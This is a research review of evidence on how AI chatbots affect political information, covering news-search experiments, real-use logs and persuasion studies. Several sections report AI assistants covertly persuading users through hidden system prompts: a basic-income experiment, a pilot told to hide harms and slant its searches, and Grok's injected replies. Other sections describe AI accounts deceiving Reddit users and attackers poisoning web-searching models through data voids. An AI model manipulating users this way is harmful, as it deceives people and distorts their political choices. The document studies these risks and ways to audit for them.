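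Lee and colleagues later analysed the records, using a program to sort the archive into 58 news topics, such as immigration and the Supreme Court. Each article could belong partly to several topics. They measured shared information as the amount each person consumed on the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. An article that is 60% about those topics adds 0.6 to that amount. They calculated the effective number of topics with the same formula as the Hill-Shannon index.

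| | Ordinary search | With AI answers | With AI answers, counting only opened articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
| Readers who met a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of each reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

Shared information rose by 69%, and each reader's consumption spread over more topics. Both could happen because readers received more of everything, with information on the other 44 topics rising by 95%. The effective number of topics across the whole audience also rose slightly, from 44.4 to 46.4. This is evidence against the fear that AI answers both narrow readers' interests and leave them with less in common.

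The last column shows that the answers themselves account for 98% of the increase in shared information. When only opened articles are counted, the difference in topics per reader is plausibly between 0.10 fewer and 0.16 more, a fairly precise null result. The articles people opened did move away from the most popular topics, but by less than when answers are also counted.

With AI answers, readers opened an article from the ordinary list after 32% of searches instead of 53%, and opened one of the cited articles after 14%. They searched again straight away after 22% of searches, up from 10%. Readers opened fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so the amount of article content per reader rose by about 6%.

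### How much an answer counts

The researchers counted each answer shown on the screen as one opened article. The paper's totals suggest that the average answer had fewer than 100 words and the average article about 1,200. By their main measure, information per reader rose by 82%, but the number of words in the answers and opened articles rose by only 14%. Counting each answer as half an article, which is still a high weight for a text less than a tenth as long, cut the gain in topics from 0.97 to 0.61.

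The researchers also inferred what an answer was about from the articles it cited. Suppose an answer on the minimum wage cites four articles, one each on economics, national politics, restaurants and schools. The researchers would count four topics for the reader, even if the answer used only one sentence from each of three of the articles. Opening one of those articles would usually add only one topic. Some of the increase may therefore come from how the researchers scored answers.

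The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the number of topics rose in every alternative analysis the researchers tried, but by very different amounts. When they refitted the program and got 72 topics instead of 58, the gain shrank to 0.32. When they estimated topics from the text of the answers, the gain grew to 4.22, perhaps because the program classifies short texts poorly.

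Another problem is that Lee and colleagues calculated the number of topics only for readers with at least two articles or answers. These readers made up 30% of the ordinary group but 61% of the group with AI answers, and nearly half of that 61% qualified only because answers counted. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that these subsets are. The figures for shared information avoid this problem because they include everyone.

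The finding that readers had more in common is based on an average that includes pairs in which one person read nothing the researchers could classify, and AI answers reduced the number of such pairs. Among pairs in which both people had read something, similarity rose or fell depending on whether the researchers let an article have several topics or only one.

The Post ran the experiment itself and didn't disclose how its software assigned readers. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Lee and colleagues compared people who first searched on the same day and adjusted for earlier behaviour, which barely changed the results. The experiment also covered the last weeks of a US presidential campaign. Leaving out political topics didn't reverse any of the main findings, but it reduced the fall in the share going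 to the ten most popular topics from 4.0 percentage points to as little as 1.8.

### Topics, viewpoints and publishers

Lee and colleagues state that overlap in topics doesn't mean that readers met the same articles, facts or viewpoints. Similarly, someone who reads about more topics doesn't necessarily meet more viewpoints. A person who asks only about the minimum wage and reads four economists who disagree may meet more views than a person who reads about three topics, but would score lower on breadth of topics.

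The Post also limited the tool to its own published work and had it give no answer when it found too little relevant reporting, according to infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024). The tool could include any disagreement that the Post had covered, but couldn't send readers to a publication with different editors and priorities.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above many search results, draw on the whole web. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested them on 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some people, the extension removed the summaries and closed the gap they left, which people generally didn't notice. The summaries would have appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on 38 ordinary results per 100 searches with the summaries and 61 without them.

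A later ProMarket account of the experiment puts the reduction at 39.8% instead of 38%. At the Post, extra searches made up for the lost clicks, but Google users with summaries didn't search more often, so they visited fewer outside sites overall. They were also no more satisfied with their searches than users without summaries.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether summaries widen a person's range of sources. A Google summary can combine several outlets that its reader would never have opened, but it replaces visits in which the reader could have found an argument that the summary left out. The summary's links don't make up for those lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users very rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI Overviews, whereas the Post's readers clicked on cited sources after one search in seven. Neither experiment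 measured exposure to viewpoints, which would require comparing the positions in the summaries with those in the articles people would otherwise have read.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

To test covert persuasion in everyday use, Velez and colleagues built their own AI assistant, with features such as web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants who already used another assistant could bring their preferences with them. After four weeks, by which time their trust in the new assistant had risen slightly, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

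- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people kept the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work, money and AI. The assistant's hidden instruction was to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Someone asking how to budget after losing a job might have read that regular payments to everyone would soften such shocks, or that the payments would cost too much. Participants chose what to talk about but received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

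At the end of the experiment, 2,566 people rated their support for basic income on three five-point questions. The covert assistant had an effect of 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on that scale, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069 SD. This effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect of the covert assistant and no sign that one was building up.

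### Why the covert effect was small

The first reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but only a third had done so after five weeks. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. At the previous pace, reaching the same number of people would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with these changes, 40% of the group never saw the assistant mention basic income.

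Some of the mentions were hedged and did not argue for the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by the 51-point rise in exposure to the intended argument gives an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the argument reached.

If rarity alone explained the difference, the estimated effect on people who met the argument would be close to 0.36 SD. It is about a fifth of that, and although the estimate is uncertain, even the top of its plausible range, 0.136 SD, is well under half of 0.36 SD. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert assistant, and rarity accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about five to be explained by something else.

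Timing probably explains part of the remainder. People rated basic income within minutes of the open conversation, but many had last encountered the covert argument days or weeks before the survey. Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of people who, in the day before the final survey, had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income. Among those the argument reached, the effect was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. For openings in the previous week, it was 0.087 SD. This pattern would fit an effect that fades with time, but people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and the 0.14 estimate has a standard error of 0.05.

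The covert message was also much weaker. When the assistant did bring up basic income, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chats. A brief aside also gives people little reason to raise objections and hear them answered. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the rarity of these mentions cut the effect by about half, the delay cut it by half again, and the weaker message and other differences explain a further factor of two or three.

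To test whether more exposure increased persuasion, the researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but didn't seem to be more persuaded. However, the test was too imprecise to detect the small difference that would result if every conversation had the same effect. People in the covert group had about 1.2 such conversations on average, so each would have moved them by about 0.03 SD, and the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third.

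In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation with one of the two models behind the assistant moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 standard deviations (DeepSeek V3.2) or 0.82 (Claude Sonnet 5), so the models' inability to persuade doesn't explain the result.

The timing problem also affects the comparison between 0.034 and 0.36. The team had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In one of the earlier persuasion experiments, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation's effect would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is about four times the covert effect instead of ten.

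### What users noticed

Users of the covert assistant were more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that deployed such an assistant could lose some customers.

All four differences are small and only just statistically significant. Trust in the assistant didn't fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent. However, people were paid for ten conversations a week, which would have kept many from dropping the assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have left without payment.

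Participants' sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 SD in the open conversation, about twelve times as much as in the covert version. Hiding the persuasion gained little, because the covert version also had only about a tenth of the effect on attitudes.

Some participants sensed bias, but that doesn't settle whether the influence was manipulative. They had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive information, whereas a company's customers would not have agreed to this. The assistant had instructions to pass off a planned argument as a natural continuation of the conversation. If manipulation is influence that people can't easily become aware of, a commercial product that did this would probably count as manipulative, even if it changed almost nobody's mind.

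### A more effective covert instruction

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had tried a different hidden instruction on the same participants. It applied only when people brought up social media. The assistant argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, then surveyed them.

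The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer significant. In one effect that lasted longer than most, people who had used the one-sided assistant were still less likely eight weeks afterwards to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 SD.

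The paper uses this pilot as evidence that an equivalent hidden prompt can persuade when people are directed to a subject. But the two prompts were quite different. The social media version had no one-or-two-sentence limit. It told the assistant not to volunteer any harms, to steer the conversation back to the benefits if the user raised one, and to word its web searches to find favourable evidence. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what a determined operator could do than of how well the restrained prompt worked.

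The pilot also represents a more natural form of covert influence, in which an assistant slants its answer when a user asks about a subject. An assistant that has to slip basic income into a conversation about budgets will rarely find an opening. Because participants were paid, the pilot can't show how often people would otherwise ask, but when they did ask, a hidden slant changed their views and their beliefs about the scientific evidence.

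### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because such experiments guarantee a conversation that a real chatbot can't force on its users. The evidence is strong for the kind of influence they tested, because they compared survey and field experiments in the same sample, on the same issue, and found a large gap. In terms of Zaller's model, their assistant had trouble getting its message both received and accepted.

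Several features of the experiment should have made persuasion easier than usual. Participants had weak opinions about the issue, and the researchers paid them to talk to the assistant and nudged them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. The sample was more politically engaged than voters in general, and fewer than one in a thousand invited people enrolled, so the participants may be unusual in other ways.

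Other features point the opposite way, as the researchers acknowledge:

- They tested a single issue. A company could slant answers on many subjects at once, though that would give outsiders more chances to detect it.
- They kept the instruction restrained to avoid suspicion.
- They changed only the system prompt. Post-training for persuasion, which raised the effect of some models by as much as half in survey experiments, might do more.
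- They did not have the assistant draw on biased sources about basic income. Political groups that fill the web with favourable pages could influence a chatbot's answers without its developer's involvement.
- Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, and they knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information.

The last of these probably matters less than it seems. Orchinik and Rand found that a warning cut persuasion by about half, but their participants read it in the same session as the conversation. In this experiment, people read a general disclosure when they joined, weeks before the covert instruction began. Everyone received the disclosure, including the people the open conversation persuaded, so it can't easily explain the gap between the open and covert conversations.

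Others had doubted the laboratory results before this experiment appeared. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judged that the AIs' advantage probably doesn't carry over to the wider world. A week before Velez and colleagues posted their paper, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. The absence of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones, but little evidence against an effect of 0.034 SD, which nobody could detect in an election result.

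An earlier experiment on Reddit suggests that chatbots can persuade people outside a survey when those people want to argue. For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a forum where users post their opinions and invite others to change them. The users thought they were talking to other people. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 of the marks that users award to arguments that changed or seriously challenged their view, or about one for every 13 comments. But this forum attracts users who are unusually open to persuasion, and the marks don't show whether any change lasted.

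Small effects can also matter at scale. The covert assistant's estimated effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment was 1 point in the intended direction, with a plausible range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. If the true effect were 1 point and every voter used such an assistant, it could change the result of a referendum only if the vote were close.

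Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could catch a company that gave its chatbot a hidden instruction to argue for a view, since the instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions every week and look for a sudden change. That would work well if the chatbot argued for the same side with everyone. The assistant in their study argued in opposite directions depending on what each person already believed, so an auditor would have needed accounts with known and differing opinions. The auditor would also have needed many ordinary conversations about money and work, because the assistant did this in about one conversation in 30.

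## Records and surveys of real use

In the covert persuasion experiment, 40% of people never saw the assistant mention basic income, even with payments and nudges towards economics. A chatbot's chance to influence people's politics depends partly on how often they bring up political subjects when nobody is paying them. Logs of real conversations give a fairly good idea of how often this happens, and surveys add what people say about their own use.

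### How often politics comes up

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025. WildChat contains chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat came mainly from a site where people compare models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users published themselves through share links.

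A language model labelled the users' messages, and a conversation counted as political if at least one message concerned government or public power, including elections, wars and questions about how a welfare benefit works. By this broad definition, 3.3% of the chats in WildChat were political, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat. The ShareChat figure is a poor guide to private use because people choose which chats to share. When Zu compared the labels with human judgements of 3,000 messages, the model had correctly labelled 92% of the political messages, but 23% of the messages it labelled political were not. The percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

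Few of these conversations were about elections. They made up 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, or about 0.16% of all its conversations.

Anthropic publishes more recent statistics on the use of Claude. The table combines Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) with *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's public data.

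| Period | What counted | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anything related to elections, on all Anthropic's products | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | The same | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026, US | Conversations mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| One week before mid-October 2026, US | Conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
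| The same week, US | Conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026, US | Conversations touching on politics | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026, US | Conversations about elections or voting | Over 5% |

Different definitions probably account for most of the apparent rise in political use, which was more than tenfold between spring and October 2026. A conversation about a school essay that mentions immigration policy would count in October's broad category but might not have counted in the spring. The rise in election conversations between October and Election Day is much more likely to be real, because both figures use nearly the same category.

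A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If every user has 200 chatbot conversations a month and one of them is about politics, politics makes up only 0.5% of conversations even though every user has discussed it. None of these sources reports the share of users who discuss politics.

People also use chatbots when they have a decision to make. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held theirs later. The primaries raised the political share of conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Only two of 210 topics rose more than politics did in the states with May primaries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

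This timing makes the persuasion experiments somewhat less reassuring. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, so a conversation on election day can affect a person's vote more than one held months earlier.

### What people ask for

Zu sorted 248,935 political messages by purpose and found that 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for help with a document, such as a translation or summary. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

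Users stated a political position of their own in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. In most of the experiments on sycophancy, people told the chatbot their opinion or leaning. A chatbot can't agree with an opinion it hasn't been given, so those experiments may describe a fairly unusual kind of political conversation. However, a question can reveal a leaning without stating it, and a chatbot with memory may have stored the user's views from an earlier chat.

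Major events can make conversations more opinionated. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. American users didn't discuss politics much more often afterward, but when they did, they were more likely to state an opinion, their language was more emotional, and their positions were more extreme. Users in other countries showed no comparable change. If sycophancy makes political views more extreme, it probably has more opportunity to do so in the days after an election than in an ordinary week.

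In Anthropic's October analysis, people asked directly how to vote in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. The estimate is rough, since 0.01% of the 250,000 conversations sampled is only 25. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

The exceptions may matter more than these averages suggest. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or making a choice in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have usually heard few of the arguments in these contests, and persuasion experiments have tended to find larger effects when people have heard few arguments. A chatbot might therefore have a good deal of influence on someone's vote for a judge even if it has very little on their vote for president.

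Someone who asks only for information can also be influenced by which facts the answer includes. A voter who asks where two candidates stand on the minimum wage may read that one wants $15 and the other opposes any increase, but not that the second wants larger tax credits for low-paid workers. Zu classified only what users wrote, so the study can't show which positions they saw in the answers.

The effect on viewpoint exposure may also differ between countries. In WildChat, 5.8% of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa were political, compared with 2.3% from North America. The share was also higher where governments restrict the internet (3.9%) than where they don't (2.9%). People in these places may turn to chatbots because other information is scarce, censored or distrusted. If so, a chatbot could widen the range of views they meet more than it would for an American with hundreds of news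 sites to choose from. Alternatively, the people there who reach a public ChatGPT service may be unusually interested in politics. Zu's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic acknowledges that companies analysing their own logs often study their own questions rather than those of independent researchers, while public datasets overrepresent casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations, using a tool that returns categories and counts without showing them the conversations. More arrangements like this would help, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads people.

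### What people say in surveys

Surveys can measure how many people use chatbots at all, which logs leave out. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, said they used them to search for information.

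Far fewer people say they use chatbots for politics. Zu cites survey evidence from Lipka and Eddy (2025) that only a small minority of Americans used them for news or political information. Zu also cites cross-national research by Ross Arguedas (2026), which found that such use was uneven and largely practical.

These answers may understate how often people meet political arguments through a chatbot. A waiter who asks whether a higher minimum wage would affect their hours might consider that a question about work and tell a pollster that they never discuss politics with AI. A researcher reading the log would probably label the conversation political. Surveys also depend on memory, and few people remember every question they have asked a chatbot.

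### Questions that a search engine couldn't answer

Logs can also give some idea of whether chatbots widen or narrow what people look for. *From Searchable to Non-Searchable* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled 234,839 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025, with at most 2,000 from any week, to find out how many of the questions a search engine could plausibly have answered.

A language model labelled 3,000 questions as searchable or not, and people checked the labels. The researchers then trained a program on these examples and ran it on the remaining questions. It classed 21% of questions as searchable. In a check with equal numbers of searchable and non-searchable questions, it was right 91% of the time.

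The figure of almost 80% is easy to misread. The program labeled a question searchable only if its confidence was at least 90%, so the non-searchable group includes uncertain cases. That group also includes many requests for images, fiction, role play or editing. Google can't fix the grammar in a letter, for example, but someone who asks ChatGPT to do it doesn't meet any new views.

To measure diversity, Yu and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They found the average position of all the texts in a group, then measured the distance from there to the most unusual text:

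diversity = max ‖*xᵢ* − *x̄*‖,

where *xᵢ* is the position of one text and *x̄* is the average. The score was 1.083 for non-searchable questions and 1.042 for searchable ones, which the researchers take as evidence that people range more widely when they ask things a search engine can't answer.

This evidence is weak because the score depends on a single extreme text, and the non-searchable group was nearly four times as large, so it had more chances to include one. As a check, the researchers used the distance that 95% of texts fall within, which leaves out the extremes. They describe the results as similar, but the paper gives the same figure, 1.0329, for both groups. Unless that is a misprint, typical non-searchable questions were no more spread out than searchable ones.

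The researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers to searchable questions with Google's results for the same questions. Google's top five results scored 1.052 and ChatGPT's answers scored 1.027. Google also scored higher when the researchers used only its top result, so that it no longer had five chances per question to produce an outlier. Google scored higher on most topics. The clearest exception was creative topics, where ChatGPT scored 1.190 and Google scored 1.114.

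This agrees with Wright and colleagues' audit, in which even GPT-5's answers contained less varied claims than a basic Google search. The two studies measured diversity in very different ways, which makes it more likely that chatbots' answers are narrower overall. But Yu and colleagues' score pools the answers to many unrelated questions, so it can't be used to determine whether one person who asks about the minimum wage sees two positions or five.

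A narrower range of answers matters only when a question has more than one valid answer, as most questions seem to. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model classified 75% of 500 English-language questions from WildChat as having more than one valid answer.

People who choose Google over ChatGPT now often see an AI's answer anyway. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews appeared for 65.6% of its test queries, ranging from 17.4% of shopping queries to 94.6% of requests for a simple explanation.

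### Whether narrow answers lead to narrow questions

Yu and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which narrow answers lead people to ask narrower questions. They used a regression to predict how unusual a person's next question would be from how unusual ChatGPT's last answer was, controlling for how unusual the person's previous question had been. An answer one standard deviation more unusual was associated with a next question that was 0.50% more unusual.

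More diverse answers and wider exploration go together in the data, and the researchers suggest that the answers could inspire people to explore. But nobody randomly assigned the answers, so the data don't establish that they do. A user inventing a fantasy world might ask for strange ideas, get strange answers and ask for more, while a user correcting a spreadsheet formula asks similar questions and gets similar answers. Diverse answers would then predict diverse questions even if neither user paid attention to what ChatGPT wrote. Adjusting for the previous question removes only part of this problem, because one message doesn't fully reveal what someone is trying to do.

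Users' questions also became 4.6% less diverse between the start of a conversation and its 70th turn. Part of the drop may come from people asking follow-up questions about the last answer, which the researchers saw when they read some of the conversations. However, very few tasks need 70 turns, so conversations that last that long may differ from the rest. An experiment that randomly gave users broader or narrower answers, then recorded what they asked next, could test the feedback loop directly. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with slanted chatbots, but only the supportive one clearly changed what people asked.

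Some of the narrowing may begin before the model's first answer. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users looking for information opened with a narrow question in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users. ChatGPT users also tended to continue old conversations instead of starting new ones, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats limited how far they explored even when they began broadly.

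WildChat is also an imperfect guide to ordinary use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that very heavy users make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that didn't look like conversation. Yu and colleagues limited how many conversations they took from each week but kept the later weeks, so the fall they found in the searchable share of questions could partly reflect a change in the people or programs sending the messages. Zu's figures for WildChat also include the period from September 2024.

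### Attempts to influence what chatbots tell people

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This is the best-known case of a chatbot pushing a political claim on people who hadn't asked about it. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

Users noticed quickly because the chatbot had answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. A prompt that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. The known cases may therefore be mostly the obvious ones, and they are a poor guide to how often operators slant their chatbots' answers.

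People outside the company can also try to change a chatbot's answers. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites has published an enormous number of articles that few people read, and many researchers suspect that it intends them for language models. Models might learn from such articles in training or retrieve them when answering users.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examined ChatGPT's search records from September and October 2025. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, read only a small share of the links it found, and cited fewer still. The paper found no reliable rule for how ChatGPT worded its queries, which makes it hard for an attacker to write a page that ChatGPT will choose.

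An attacker is more likely to succeed in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, because there is less competition. In a low-profile election, such as one for county judge, there may be little written about a candidate beyond their own website, and voters are especially likely to ask a chatbot for help. A campaign would have good reason to write pages aimed at chatbots, at very little cost.

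Campaigns also use chatbots openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms sent voters text messages written by AI agents. The agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used them in his campaign.

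Some developers restrict political uses of their models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political adverts on the company's platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use its models for internal work such as planning and translation. A campaign could avoid such rules by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

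### Why so little persuasion is visible

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert persuaders, write that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's persuasive ability (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). So far there is little sign of anyone using it to great effect, which Tadepalli takes as evidence against superhuman persuasion. Persuasive models are cheap and widely available, and campaigns, companies and governments have strong reasons to use them. If they still have no conspicuous results, persuasive skill probably isn't what limits political influence.

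Campaigns are most likely limited by how hard it is to get strangers to talk to their chatbots. This fits the logs, which show that people mostly use chatbots for practical tasks and, when they raise politics, usually want a fact or a document. Only about 0.002% of US Claude conversations broke Anthropic's election rules, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone planning a serious influence campaign could avoid a company that monitors for it.

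Others reply that a slow or hidden effect could be large and still go unnoticed. Suppose chatbots raise support for a $15 minimum wage by 0.1 percentage points a month. After five years, support would be 6 points higher, enough to decide many referendums. But two polls of 1,000 people each can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 4.4 points, so it would take more than three and a half years for them to detect the change. Averaging many polls would reveal it sooner, but commentators could attribute it to many other causes, such as rising prices or a popular candidate.

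An effect on everyone is also hard to trace to its cause. The analysis of the May primaries could detect a change of 0.1 points in people's conversations because it compared states that voted in May with states that didn't. If most people use similar chatbots that lean the same way, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

The covert persuasion experiment did have such a group and found no sign of an effect building up. But an effect of 0.1 points a month would have reached only about 0.2 points in eight weeks, far too small for that experiment to detect.

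This reply also has a weakness, since someone can always propose an effect too small or too slow for existing data to detect. It shows that gradual influence is possible but gives no reason to think it is happening. Tadepalli's argument is convincing against very large effects on national elections, but much less so for a judicial race or an obscure ballot measure, where there may be no polls and a few hundred votes can decide the result.
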